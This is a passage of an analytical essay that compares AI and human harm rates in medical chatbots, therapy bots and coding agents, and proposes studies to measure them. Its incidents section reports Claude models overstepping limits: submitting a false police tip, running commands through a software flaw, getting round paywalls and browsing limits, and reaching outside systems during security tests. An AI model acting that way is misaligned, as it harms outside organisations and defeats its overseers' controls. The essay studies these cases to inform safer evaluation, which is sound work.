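In an example with invented numbers, 10,000 people have a new symptom and 200 of them are seriously ill. Missing a serious illness has a severity weight of 10, and needless alarm or treatment has a weight of 1.

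| What people do | Serious illnesses missed | Cases of needless alarm or treatment | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Search the web | 70 | 250 | 950 |
| Ask the assistant | 60 | 200 | 800 |
| See a clinician | 20 | 150 | 350 |

The assistant reduces harm by 20 percent for people who would otherwise do nothing, but more than doubles it for people who would otherwise see a clinician. If a fifth of its users would have seen a clinician and the rest would have done nothing, the baseline is 870 and the assistant does slightly better. If half would have seen a clinician, the baseline is 675 and the assistant does worse. The assistant breaks even when about 31 percent of its users would have seen a clinician.

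That share can change while the software stays the same. As people come to trust an assistant, more of them may skip the doctor, which could turn a net benefit into a net harm. For people who ask the assistant and still see the doctor, as Simo did, the right comparison is between a doctor alone and a doctor plus the assistant.

OpenAI's case for ChatGPT in health relies on comparing it with having no help. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) draws attention to people in "hospital deserts", and Willison (2026) quotes an OpenAI finance executive, Chengpeng Mou, who said they send ChatGPT about 600,000 healthcare messages a week. Mou defined a hospital desert as a place that is a 30-minute drive from the nearest hospital. Some of these people have a family doctor nearby, so living in a hospital desert doesn't mean they have nobody else to ask.

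Mou also said that seven in ten messages arrive outside clinic hours. That is roughly the share to expect if people sent messages without regard to clinic hours, since a clinic that opens 40 hours a week is closed for 76 percent of the week and for about 64 percent of the hours when most people are awake. The figure is therefore little evidence that people turn to ChatGPT because the doctor is unavailable.

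### Simulated cases

The most impressive results compare AI with doctors on written cases. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that works through a case by asking for information, ordering tests and revising its diagnosis. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports the results.

| Share of correct diagnoses | MAI-DxO | Physicians with reference materials | Physicians without them |
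|---|---|---|---|
| 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% | 22% |

On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, the system was right 80 percent of the time and physicians 47 percent.

This is a real human baseline, and the gap is large. But the physicians worked alone, whereas a hospital would bring in specialists for a case that baffled one doctor. The complex cases are also far harder than most patients' cases, which probably explains why the physicians did better on the emergency set.

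The simulation also supplied the test results the system requested, whereas somebody at home with chest pain has no test results and may not know which symptoms matter. A study by researchers at Harvard and Beth Israel Deaconess, a Boston hospital, used information from real patients, and the model again did better than doctors (Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026)). But the model was given medical records that hospital staff had already written. Microsoft now plans a study at the same hospital in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO themselves, and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians'.

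Results in psychiatry depend more on the measure. *MentalHospital* (2026) tested 12 language models, 14 medical trainees and 8 experts in simulated psychiatric encounters. On objective measures of clinical competence, the best specialised medical model scored 27 percentage points below the trainees and 37 below the experts. Yet the best models scored higher than the experts for expressed empathy (2.16 against 1.22) and for the suitability of treatment (3.48 against 2.96). Users can recognise warmth much more easily than a missed diagnosis, so they may trust a chatbot because it seems warm, even though warmth is a poor guide to whether its advice is right.

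### When the public uses the model

A model's score when tested alone can be a poor guide to how well people do when they use it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, gave 1,298 people written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and where they should seek care. They randomly assigned some participants to use one of three language models, including GPT-4o, and told the others to use any source they liked.

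When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases and chose the right level of care, such as an ambulance or a routine appointment, in 56.3 percent. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2 percent. They did no better than the control group on either measure.

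Much of the loss happened in the conversation. Participants left out important details, and they did not always pick a relevant condition when a model suggested it among several others. The Nigerian health workers also had trouble choosing which advice to follow.

The study is especially useful because its control group did what people ordinarily do. But the participants acted out someone else's symptoms, and real patients may describe their own better. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may prompt users for the missing details. Diagnosing more accurately from the same incomplete description would help much less, so a repeat of the study should again measure what people decide as well as how accurate the model is.

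### A trial of a therapy chatbot

The best evidence that a chatbot can improve health comes from a trial of Therabot, which researchers at Dartmouth College built for mental health treatment. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau describe how the researchers used advertisements on Meta's platforms to recruit 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 106 to use the chatbot and 104 to a waiting list.

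Among people with depression, symptom scores fell by 6.1 points in four weeks with Therabot and by 2.6 points on the waiting list. Measuring only Therabot users before and after would have put its benefit at 6.1 points, but people on the waiting list improved by over 40 percent as much without it. The 3.5-point difference is still a substantial benefit. Participants also said they trusted the chatbot about as much as a mental health professional, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025).

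National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, an outside appraisal of the trial, concludes that such a chatbot can reduce clinical symptoms. That is right if the alternative is waiting, as it is for many people who need therapy. The trial had no group that saw a human therapist, so participants' equal trust in the chatbot is not evidence that it works as well as a therapist. People on a waiting list also know they are missing out, which may make them feel worse or delay seeking other help, and either would make the chatbot look more effective than it is.

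The result doesn't carry over easily to ChatGPT. Heinz and colleagues based Therabot on established forms of psychotherapy, and staff watched the conversations and stepped in when something went wrong. The trial was also far too small to detect a rare severe harm. Even if none of the 106 users had suffered one, the true rate could still be nearly 3 percent under the 3 ÷ N rule.

### Fewer bad replies than the last version

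Developers have much more data on what their chatbots write than on what happens to the people who read it. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares an updated GPT-5 with earlier models. It counts a reply as undesired if the reply broke guidelines that OpenAI wrote with help from clinicians.

| Conversations about suicide and self-harm | Compared with | Change |
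|---|---|---|
| Real conversations, company estimate | GPT-5 of August 2025 and earlier safeguards | 65% fewer undesired replies |
| 630 replies to difficult conversations, rated by clinicians | GPT-4o | 52% fewer |
| Over 1,000 difficult test conversations, graded automatically | Previous GPT-5 | Undesired replies fell from 23% to 9% |

These improvements are probably real, since ratings by clinicians and by software both show them. But every row compares a new version with an old one. Judging whether ChatGPT does better than people would require knowing how often a friend, a family doctor or a crisis counsellor says the wrong thing in the same conversations. After a fall from 23 to 9 percent, the chatbot would still say the wrong thing three times as often as counsellors if their rate were 3 percent, while even the old version would do better than friends if theirs were 40 percent.

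The figure for real conversations also lacks a starting rate. A 65 percent reduction could be a fall from 20 to 7 percent or from 2 to 0.7 percent, and the first would prevent ten times as many bad replies as the second. Clinicians who rated the replies agreed only 71 to 77 percent of the time, so what counts as a bad reply is partly in dispute.

Tests by different companies give very different failure rates. MindSite News' *Chatbot Safety* (2026) reports that in tests by Slingshot, which makes the therapy chatbot Ash, ChatGPT 5.2 gave harmful replies 42 percent of the time and Ash 6 percent. OpenAI had found a failure rate of 9 percent for an earlier model in its own test, which used difficult conversations about suicide. ChatGPT did not necessarily become worse between the tests, because each company chose its own conversations and its own definition of a bad reply. Neither company's results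 apply to ordinary use.

A reply can also be safe without being helpful. *VERA-MH*, a test of how chatbots respond to suicidal thoughts, deliberately measures safety, not helpfulness. A chatbot could do well on such a narrow test by giving a hotline number and saying little else, which might be worse than it looks for someone who has no one else to talk to. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025), the model seemed to engage less with users as they disclosed more risk factors.

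Experts disagree even on whether chatbots refer people to help. Nix (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, describes research that found chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to point users to resources. A panel discussion in the National Academy of Medicine's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health* credits ChatGPT and Gemini with pointing users to resources well. Both accounts could be true of different prompts or chatbot versions.

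Researchers could cheaply collect a human baseline by giving the same conversations to crisis counsellors, family doctors and ordinary people, then asking clinicians to rate the human and AI replies without knowing who wrote them. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents an open set of realistic conversations, developed with more than 80 licensed experts, that researchers could use. It covers emergencies as well as everyday stress and relationships, which are what most users bring up. The ratings would still be a process measure, because they would assess the replies and not what happened to users afterwards.

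### Counts of people in crisis

OpenAI estimated in the same October 2025 report that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users at the time, that is about 1.2 million people. Speaking of Suicide's *Chatbots and Suicide* (2025) describes reacting to such numbers with both horror and hope, and the count supports both equally.

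The count measures how many people in crisis use ChatGPT. It would double if the number of users doubled, even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. It might also rise if the chatbot became more helpful and more people confided in it. Suicidal thoughts are common without any chatbot. According to a figure cited by Platformer, 12.6 percent of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious suicidal thoughts in 2024. Slingshot's software flagged 800 of 20,000 conversations with Ash, its therapy app, as high risk, or 4 percent. That rate is far higher than OpenAI's, but a therapy app attracts people in distress, and Slingshot counted conversations while OpenAI counted users.

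Detection errors matter a lot when the condition being detected is rare. Suppose 1,500 of a million users show signs of suicidal planning, and the software catches 90 percent of them but also wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others. It will flag about 1,350 people correctly and 1,000 by mistake. An update that halved the false flags would cut the total number flagged by about a fifth, even if nobody's mental health had changed. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change its numbers significantly.

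National statistics are decent evidence against chatbots having a very large effect on suicide, but they don't settle whether there is a small one. Cato Institute (2026) argues that if chatbots were a meaningful cause of adolescent suicide, suicides should have risen along with chatbot use, whereas the American rate levelled off and fell slightly after 2018. ChatGPT was released in late 2022, so most of the levelling off has nothing to do with it. More than 48,000 Americans died by suicide in 2024, so a chatbot effect of 1 percent would be about 480 deaths in either direction, a change that other causes of year-to-year variation could easily hide.

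### Accounts of help and harm

Users generally like the advice they get, but their satisfaction is limited evidence that the advice is good. Ryan McBain, a researcher at RAND, says that survey respondents find chatbots helpful for mental health advice, and argues that people who got bad answers would probably stop using them. He also notes that chatbots flatter their users, and the Kenyan patients who received unsuitable drugs seemed content with them.

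Some users credit a chatbot with saving them. In testimony to a House committee, Wei (2025) cites a 2024 survey by Maples and colleagues of 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion chatbot. Thirty of them said it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. These reports deserve to be taken seriously, but the survey had no comparison group and could have missed people the chatbot had badly harmed, who might have stopped using it or died.

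Reports of harm have the opposite bias. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyses 185 accounts volunteered by people who believed a chatbot had contributed to a mental health crisis. It does not estimate how common such harm is or test whether the chatbot caused it. Subtracting 30 people helped from 185 harmed would be meaningless, because the two groups came from different populations and were selected in different ways.

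Lawsuits describe single cases in much more detail. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, allege that ChatGPT coached him in planning his suicide (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI replied that he had shown risk factors long before he used ChatGPT and had broken its terms of use, according to PolitiFact. A bad reply is most likely to hurt people already at risk, so earlier risk factors don't show that the chatbot made no difference, but they do make it hard to know what would have happened without it. Techdirt's *Before We Blame AI For Suicide* points out that clinicians often fail to predict suicide even in patients they are treating.

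A chatbot can harm someone without encouraging self-harm. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT repeatedly misdiagnosed Scott Winters and convinced him that seeing a doctor was unnecessary and possibly lethal. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that he collapsed and nearly died. According to the complaint, his family had urged him to get medical care. If the allegations are true, his alternative to the chatbot was a doctor, and using the chatbot left him worse off than he would have been without it.

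Sophie Rottenberg's baseline is much less clear. She died by suicide at 29, after telling ChatGPT, but not her therapist, her parents or her best friend, about her suicidal thoughts (NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026)). Without a chatbot, she might have told one of them, who could have acted, or she might have told nobody, and her chats can't show which would have happened.

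### A test that could measure the net effect

Researchers could estimate the effect without forbidding anyone to use a chatbot. In a *randomised encouragement* study, a health service would offer a randomly chosen half of its volunteers free access to an assistant and a short lesson on asking it about symptoms. The other half would get general health advice of the same length, because any message from a health service might prompt some people to see a doctor. Researchers would use health records to count late diagnoses, emergency admissions, self-harm and deaths in each half.

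Many people in the second half would use chatbots anyway. Around half of American adults already do, according to a Pew survey cited in Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Supplementary Report* (2026). Comparing users with non-users would bring back the confounding that the random offer removed, so researchers compare everyone in one half with everyone in the other and then scale the result:

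effect of using the assistant = (harm rate with encouragement − harm rate without) ÷ (share using it with encouragement − share using it without)

Suppose a study encourages half its participants to use an AI assistant, and 80 percent of them do, compared with 30 percent of the other half. If 1.9 percent of the encouraged half and 2.0 percent of the other half suffer serious harm, dividing the 0.1-percentage-point difference in harm by the 0.5 difference in the share using the assistant gives a reduction in harm of 0.2 percentage points. This result applies to the people who used the assistant because they were encouraged to, who may differ from those who were already keen.

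The design deals with the baseline problem because the second half do whatever they would ordinarily do, such as seeing a doctor, searching the web or doing nothing. Researchers could also report results separately for people with and without a regular doctor, because an assistant might help one group and harm the other, which a single average would hide.

Such a study would have to be large. Under the formula for medical trials, it would need about 73,000 people in each half to detect that effect if everyone followed their assignment. If the encouragement changed the behaviour of only half of them, it would need about 300,000 in each half, and if it changed only a fifth, about 1.9 million. A national health service or a large insurer could enrol 300,000 in each half.

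Deaths by suicide are too rare even for this. About 14 in 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year, so detecting a one-fifth drop in a year would take some 2.5 million people in each half, assuming perfect compliance. Attempts are about 45 times as common as deaths, according to figures in *VERA-MH*, but records mainly capture attempts that lead to medical treatment.

Ethics would limit the study further. Researchers could not leave people in danger without help, so both groups would need crisis numbers and clear advice on when to call an ambulance. That would make the control group safer than people who have no help, so the study would underestimate how useful the assistant is to such people. It would also be hard to justify encouraging suicidal people to rely on a chatbot with known failures. If researchers left them out, they would learn little about the users whom chatbots might help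 or harm most. A smaller trial might be acceptable for these people, with patients waiting for therapy getting either a chatbot that staff monitor or regular calls from a trained person.

Consent and privacy also complicate these studies. People who agree to link their records may be healthier or more trusting than those who refuse. Researchers can protect privacy by doing the main analysis without reading anyone's chats, but they would then miss a participant who tells the chatbot about a suicide plan. If they read the chats, they will have to act on what they find, and the study will measure the combined effect of the chatbot and their interventions.

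## Claims that AI agents do less harm than the people they replace

A person can ignore a chatbot's bad advice, but an AI agent that changes code or submits a web form may have done the damage before anybody looks. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls one of its Claude models "safer than its predecessor", it means the model scored better on a set of tests that people designed. That claim has no human baseline. The closest thing to one comes from software development, where agents and people do the same kind of work and public records show what each of them wrote.

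### Security flaws in AI-written code

Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, collected 787,562 functions (short pieces of a program that each do one job) that people had written in three programming languages. They gave each function's description to AI models, which wrote their own versions. They then scanned every version with *static analysis*, software that looks for suspicious patterns without running the code. The last two rows below come from dividing the published totals by the number and average length of the functions.

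| Security findings | People | OpenAI models | DeepSeek-Coder | Qwen2.5-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions with a finding | 5.6% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 5.7% |
| Java functions with a finding | 3.0% | 8.2% | 19.6% | 6.1% |
| C functions with a finding | 8.9% | 9.4% | 9.1% | 6.7% |
| C, findings per 1,000 functions | 207 | 172 | 178 | 132 |
| C, findings per 1,000 lines | 7.8 | 11.8 | 25.2 | 10.5 |

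The models did worse than people in Python and Java. In C, people had the most findings per function but the fewest per line, because their functions were about twice as long. Counting per function is fairer if both versions do the same job. But Improta and colleagues think the models' functions were short partly because they left out error handling and unusual cases, so the models may have avoided some flaws by doing less of the work.

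The kinds of flaws also differed. In Python, the scan found about 13,400 places where ChatGPT's code might let an attacker run commands on the computer, against 2,200 in people's code. The most common problem in people's code was failing to check for unusual conditions, which the scan found 13,200 times, against 1,500 in ChatGPT's code. Letting an attacker run commands is usually worse, so weighting the findings by severity would probably widen ChatGPT's disadvantage.

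The researchers scanned for defects separately, and a plain count of those would have favored ChatGPT instead. People's Python had 429,247 defects and ChatGPT's had 185,110. But 202,259 of the human defects were instances of a single practice, using parts of a program that its author had marked as internal, which programmers often do on purpose.

The models in the main comparison are old, and the version of ChatGPT tested was GPT-3.5. Improta and colleagues also tested a much newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, on 600 tasks, and the scan found security problems in about a third of its answers. They chose those tasks from the ones most prone to problems, so this rate can't be compared with the 3 to 9 percent for people in the table. The findings are also a process measure. The models wrote their functions for the study, so no attacker could have used the flaws and no customer could have lost data.

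### Changes to real projects

On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, people propose changes to a project by opening *pull requests*, which the project's developers accept or reject. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) studied 37,623 pull requests from five coding agents and a matched human baseline, from December 2024 to July 2025. Developers reversed 6.1 percent of changes by OpenAI's agent, Codex, about half the rate for changes by people. Across all five agents, the odds that new code contained a pattern suggesting a security weakness were 37 percent lower than for code written by people.

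This is the best evidence here for agents, and it contradicts the results for Python and Java. The agents did well mainly because they wrote fewer passwords into the code and used commands that run text as code less often. In the Java functions that Improta and colleagues scanned, all three models wrote passwords into the code more often than people did. Newer models may explain the difference. An agent can also read the rest of the project, while the older models saw only a description of one function.

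People chose which jobs to give the agents. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that Codex's pull requests contained significantly fewer commits (separately saved steps) than people's, which may mean that Codex gets simpler jobs. If so, developers will reverse fewer of its changes even if it is no more reliable than people on equally difficult jobs. The matching may not fully correct for this.

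Reversals are also an uncertain sign of harm. A team may reverse a harmless change because it no longer wants the feature, or leave a harmful one in place and fix it with another change. Partly for this reason, *Not All Agents Are Equal* also measured later edits. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) compares how often agents' and people's pull requests need a follow-up fix, and cites a finding that 22.7 percent of the problems agents had introduced, as judged by static analysis, were still in the latest version of the code.

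Studies of merged code also give agents credit for their reviewers' work. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarises research which found that developers accept agents' pull requests less often than people's. This was true of Claude Code even when its pull requests were compared with ones by the same people in the same projects. Suppose that 10 of an agent's 100 changes are dangerous and reviewers stop 8 of them, while 5 of a person's 100 are dangerous and reviewers stop 3. Two dangerous changes get through in each case. The agent is then about as safe as the person with review, but twice as dangerous if a company decides it no longer needs reviewers.

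*Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) examined 1,210 merged bug fixes from five AI agents and concluded that merging was not a reliable sign of quality. The large apparent differences in how many problems the agents introduced mostly disappeared once the researchers adjusted for how much code each agent had changed. The study compared agents only with one another, so it can't show whether people would have introduced fewer problems.

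### Incidents without a human comparison

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, falsely saying it might have information about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, so the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October.

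Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, got round a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own browsing tool. Anthropic says these cases had minimal effect on the outside world.

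These examples give neither a rate nor a human baseline. People would probably do better on some of these tasks and worse on others. Hardly anyone testing a website would send the police a false tip about a murder, but plenty of people get around paywalls. A comparison would need to count the sensitive forms and paywalls Claude encountered and record what people did when they encountered the same ones.

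Even with exposure data, an incident rate depends heavily on which measure of exposure the researcher uses. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty set-up had given it access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test of Claude Mythos 5 in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately left internet access on. The model had to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network, and in some runs it took actions beyond the test that affected real people and organisations.

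| Incidents | Exposure | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 43 test runs of Mythos 5 by the UK institute | 1 in 5 |
| 3 | 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which Claude might have had internet access | 1 in 47,000 |
| 4 | 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access | 1 in 2.3 million |
| 4 | 481 million transcripts of all kinds | 1 in 120 million |

A transcript records what a model did in one session. Most of the 481 million transcripts show no sign of internet access, without which Claude could hardly have broken into anyone's systems, so the last rate greatly understates the risk. The first row describes a powerful model with its usual safeguards off, doing a task that involves breaking into systems, so it is little guide to how an agent that books flights would behave.

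The count of incidents also depends on the search. Anthropic's first scan missed one of the four cases, from January 2026, because the company had overlooked a set of transcripts from runs with internet access.

Reports of outages and deleted data have the same gaps. *Agentic Data Environments* (Ang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) mentions an agent that deleted a company's live database and another that set off a cloud outage, but engineers also cause both kinds of failure.

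### Giving people the same test

Researchers could have given human security testers the same challenge and open connection as Mythos 5, and counted how many went beyond the challenge. The model did so in 21 percent of runs, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 10 to 36 percent. If none of 43 people had done so, the human rate would probably be below 7 percent, clearly lower than the model's. This kind of comparison needs few participants when the model fails often.

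*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models on chemistry and biology, recommends that developers who use a human baseline report how many people took part, their qualifications, how the researchers recruited them, what resources they could use and how their test differed from the model's. It recommends that developers without a human baseline explain why one would not be appropriate or feasible.

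Baselines for skill record whether people got the answer, but researchers measuring harm would also have to log everything else the participants did, because a person might get the answer by guessing a colleague's password. People who know they are being watched may behave better than usual. They also face consequences that a model does not, such as losing their job, but the effect of those consequences belongs in the baseline because it is one of the reasons people are safe to employ.

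### Whether a person plus an AI checker must be safer

A common argument for using imperfect AI is that it only has to catch some of what people miss. Radpour (2026) makes this argument in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, replying to researchers who judged AI models unsafe for laboratories because the models identified fewer than 70 percent of hazards. In one example, a person catches 80 percent of hazards and the AI catches 60 percent. Together they miss only 8 percent, so the pair is much safer than the person alone.

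The calculation multiplies two numbers:

hazards that both miss = share the person misses × share of those that the AI also misses

The second number is 40 percent only if the AI does as well on the hazards that people miss as on the others. It may do much worse on those, because some hazards are hard for both people and AI to see. The first number can also change, since people may look less carefully when they have a checker (a form of automation bias).

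| | The person catches | Both miss |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 80% | 20% |
| With AI, independent errors | 80% | 8% |
| With AI, but the person acts on only half of its warnings | 80% | 14% |
| With AI, but the person relaxes | 65% | 14% |
| With AI, but it misses 80% of what the person misses | 80% | 16% |
| With AI that shares the person's blind spots, and the person relaxes | 65% | 20.5% |

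The AI catches 60 percent of all hazards in every row that includes it. In the last row, the person and the AI both miss 16 percent of hazards because those are hard to catch. The person misses another 15 percent through relaxing, and the AI misses about three tenths of these, which adds 4.5 points to the pair's miss rate. Each problem alone leaves the pair safer than the person working alone, but the last two together cancel the whole benefit.

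Radpour accepts that shared errors are the most dangerous case and that the benefit depends on people acting on the warnings. But he also writes that an advisory AI's errors are largely unrelated to human lapses, and that claim is in dispute. His best evidence is a clinical study in which AI advice cut diagnostic errors from 22 to 12 percent. At face value, the advice corrected about 45 percent of the errors doctors would have made, so combining human judgment with AI advice can work. It can also fail, as in Lehman and colleagues' study, where radiologists found slightly fewer of the cancers when they used the older mammography software.

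Radpour's calculation also leaves out the harm that a checker adds. He calls false alarms "operational friction", but in breast screening they led to biopsies. The tool in the Kenyan clinics sometimes gave unsafe advice.

*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) models the opposite danger, that a safety engineer who sees an AI's list of hazards first will look for little else. In the model, the engineer alone finds 85 percent of hazards and the AI alone finds 65 percent. Siddique assumes that the list narrows what the engineer considers, takes most of the engineer's time to check, makes the engineer doubt any hazard the AI did not mention, and leads managers to cut the time available. The engineer then finds fewer than 9 percent of the hazards the AI missed, and together they find 68 percent of all hazards.

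Siddique says these assumptions are illustrative, and the 17-point fall is much larger than the 2-point fall in the mammography study. A fall of that size is possible, though, because he cites a field experiment with 758 consultants in which AI help lowered performance by 19 points on tasks that the AI was bad at. By his formula, the AI would have to find about 84 percent of hazards by itself for the pair to match the engineer. He puts this threshold at 74 percent, but at that level the pair would find only 76 percent of hazards by the same formula.

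The order in which the engineer and the AI work may matter more than the quality of the AI. In Siddique's model, an engineer who finishes a list of hazards before asking the AI for gaps finds 90 percent of hazards instead of 68 percent, with the same AI. This assumes that the engineer works just as hard on the first list despite knowing that the AI will check it.

Researchers could settle much of this cheaply by planting known faults in code and randomly assigning reviewers to work with or without the AI. About 255 planted faults in each group would be enough to distinguish a miss rate of 8 percent from 16 percent, if the faults were independent. Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, so the study would be better for comparing review with and without the AI than for predicting how many real faults get through.

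A person or another AI system usually checks the code that a coding agent writes. If the same model both writes and checks the code, it is especially likely to miss the same errors in both steps.

### Failure rates that change with automation

Srivastava and Sah make a similar assumption in their formula for expected loss. In it, a system is equally likely to fail however much freedom it has, so more automation raises risk only by making each failure more likely to cause harm.

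Suppose a coding assistant makes an error in 2 percent of tasks and the engineer misses a tenth of these errors, leaving 2 harmful errors per 1,000 tasks. If the same model works as an agent and three tenths of its errors get through, the figure rises to 6. But an agent may also make more errors, because a mistake in an early step can spoil later ones. If it makes errors in 3 percent of tasks, the figure is 9, and a formula that assumes the error rate stays at 2 percent would underestimate the increase.

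Srivastava and Sah mention two ways the assumption can fail. A company may test a system more thoroughly before giving it more freedom, which would make it fail less often. Or an automated system may handle so many decisions that it meets more unusual cases. Which matters more will differ between companies, so researchers should measure the failure rate at each level of automation.

Srivastava and Sah's main example is Knight Capital, an American trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 because of a faulty software update. They work backwards from the loss to a 98 percent chance that the update would fail. The same method would give a chance of zero for any update that went well, so a single disaster can establish little about failure rates.

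### A randomised study of coding agents

A software company could compare agents with engineers by assigning code changes to them at random. A manager would list changes that either could make, without knowing who would get each one, and a computer would assign them. This would remove the confounding in the pull-request studies, where people gave agents the jobs that seemed to suit them. If an agent gave up and an engineer finished the job, the change would still count in the agents' group.

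Engineers who already use AI assistants should keep them, because otherwise the study would measure a way of working that the company has abandoned. The agent's version, permissions and instructions should stay the same throughout.

Work by AI agents and by people should be reviewed to the same standard, and researchers should record how long the reviews take. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, GitHub Copilot's changes drew the most human reviews and requests for corrections. A company that saved an hour of writing but spent two on review would save no time overall, and might take the review time from other safety work.

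Researchers would follow every change for a fixed period and weight each incident by severity, measured for example in hours of lost service, money lost or the number of people whose data leaked. They would also record anything the agent did outside the change, such as deleting files or sending messages. The follow-up needs to be long, since the Philadelphia police went 81 days without knowing about the false tip. The people who investigate incidents should not know whether a person or an AI wrote the code, but they may be able to guess. Improta and colleagues found that AI-written code was shorter and more repetitive than people's, and statistically distinct in style.

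The usual sample-size formula gives the number of changes such a study would need to detect a halving.

| Event | Rate for engineers | Rate for agents | Changes in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change reversed | 12% | 6% | 350 |
| Serious incident | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 47,000 |
| Very severe incident | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 200,000 | 4.7 million |

A study could therefore learn about reversals within days, but studying serious incidents would take 94,000 changes across the two groups, two and a half times the number of pull requests in the *Not All Agents Are Equal* dataset. A company that makes 10,000 suitable changes a week would need about nine weeks to reach that total, plus perhaps three months of follow-up, and by then it may have a newer agent. The study would need even more changes if incidents cluster in a few fragile projects.

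### Harm per change and total harm

Agents are fast and cheap, so a company that adopts them will probably make more changes. The formula for the net safety effect uses a single figure for exposure, which assumes that the amount of work stays the same. When it doesn't, the calculation becomes:

net change in harm = (agents' changes × harm per change) − (people's changes × harm per change)

If agents halve the harm per change, total harm still rises once they make more than twice as many changes as the people they replace. It can rise much faster if the number of reviewers stays the same, because each change then gets less attention. The figures below are invented.

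| | Changes | Dangerous changes per 1,000, before review | Share that reviewers stop | Incidents per 1,000 changes | Total incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 20,000 | 5 | 80% | 1 | 20 |
| Agents, same volume | 20,000 | 2.5 | 80% | 0.5 | 10 |
| Agents, triple volume | 60,000 | 2.5 | 80% | 0.5 | 30 |
| Agents, triple volume, hurried review | 60,000 | 2.5 | 50% | 1.25 | 75 |

A study that randomly assigned individual changes to agents or people would measure only the first two rows, so its result would be that agents halve the harm. To measure the other rows, a company would have to randomly choose which teams get agents, then count every incident in every team, whoever caused it. It would need many teams because incidents vary so much between them.

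The extra work may be worthwhile even if it causes more incidents. Some of the additional changes may fix security holes that engineers never had time for, and a team-level count would reflect the incidents those fixes prevented. If the other changes are features that customers value, the company might reasonably accept some extra risk, much as people accept more road deaths when they drive more, but it could not then say that agents had made its software safer.

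### Failures too rare to count

No company is likely to run 9.4 million changes through one frozen version of an agent. Even if one did, the calculation assumes that incidents are independent, but one flaw in a widely used model could cause thousands of them in a day. Ang and colleagues argue that a good average is not enough, because the benefits of agents build up gradually while the worst harms arrive suddenly and are hard to reverse.

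Their answer is to limit the damage in advance. Agents would work on isolated copies of data, and the system would keep earlier versions so that people could undo any change. Time limits also help. If Knight Capital's losses mounted at a steady rate, a switch that halted trading after 5 minutes would have cut them from $440 million to about $49 million, however likely the fault was.

Testing these barriers is much faster than waiting for disasters. Suppose an agent tries to delete live data once in 10,000 changes. If a barrier stops 3,000 test attempts without a failure, its failure rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. Multiplying the two rates gives less than one deletion in 10 million changes, a rate that no trial could establish directly.

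That multiplication has the same weakness as the argument about two checkers, because it assumes that the agent's attempts are no more likely to get past the barrier than the test attempts were. Fortune reports that Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour in its October report to what it calls "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. The test attempts should therefore come from capable agents that need to get past the barrier to finish a task, and the company should keep a backup that the agent cannot reach.
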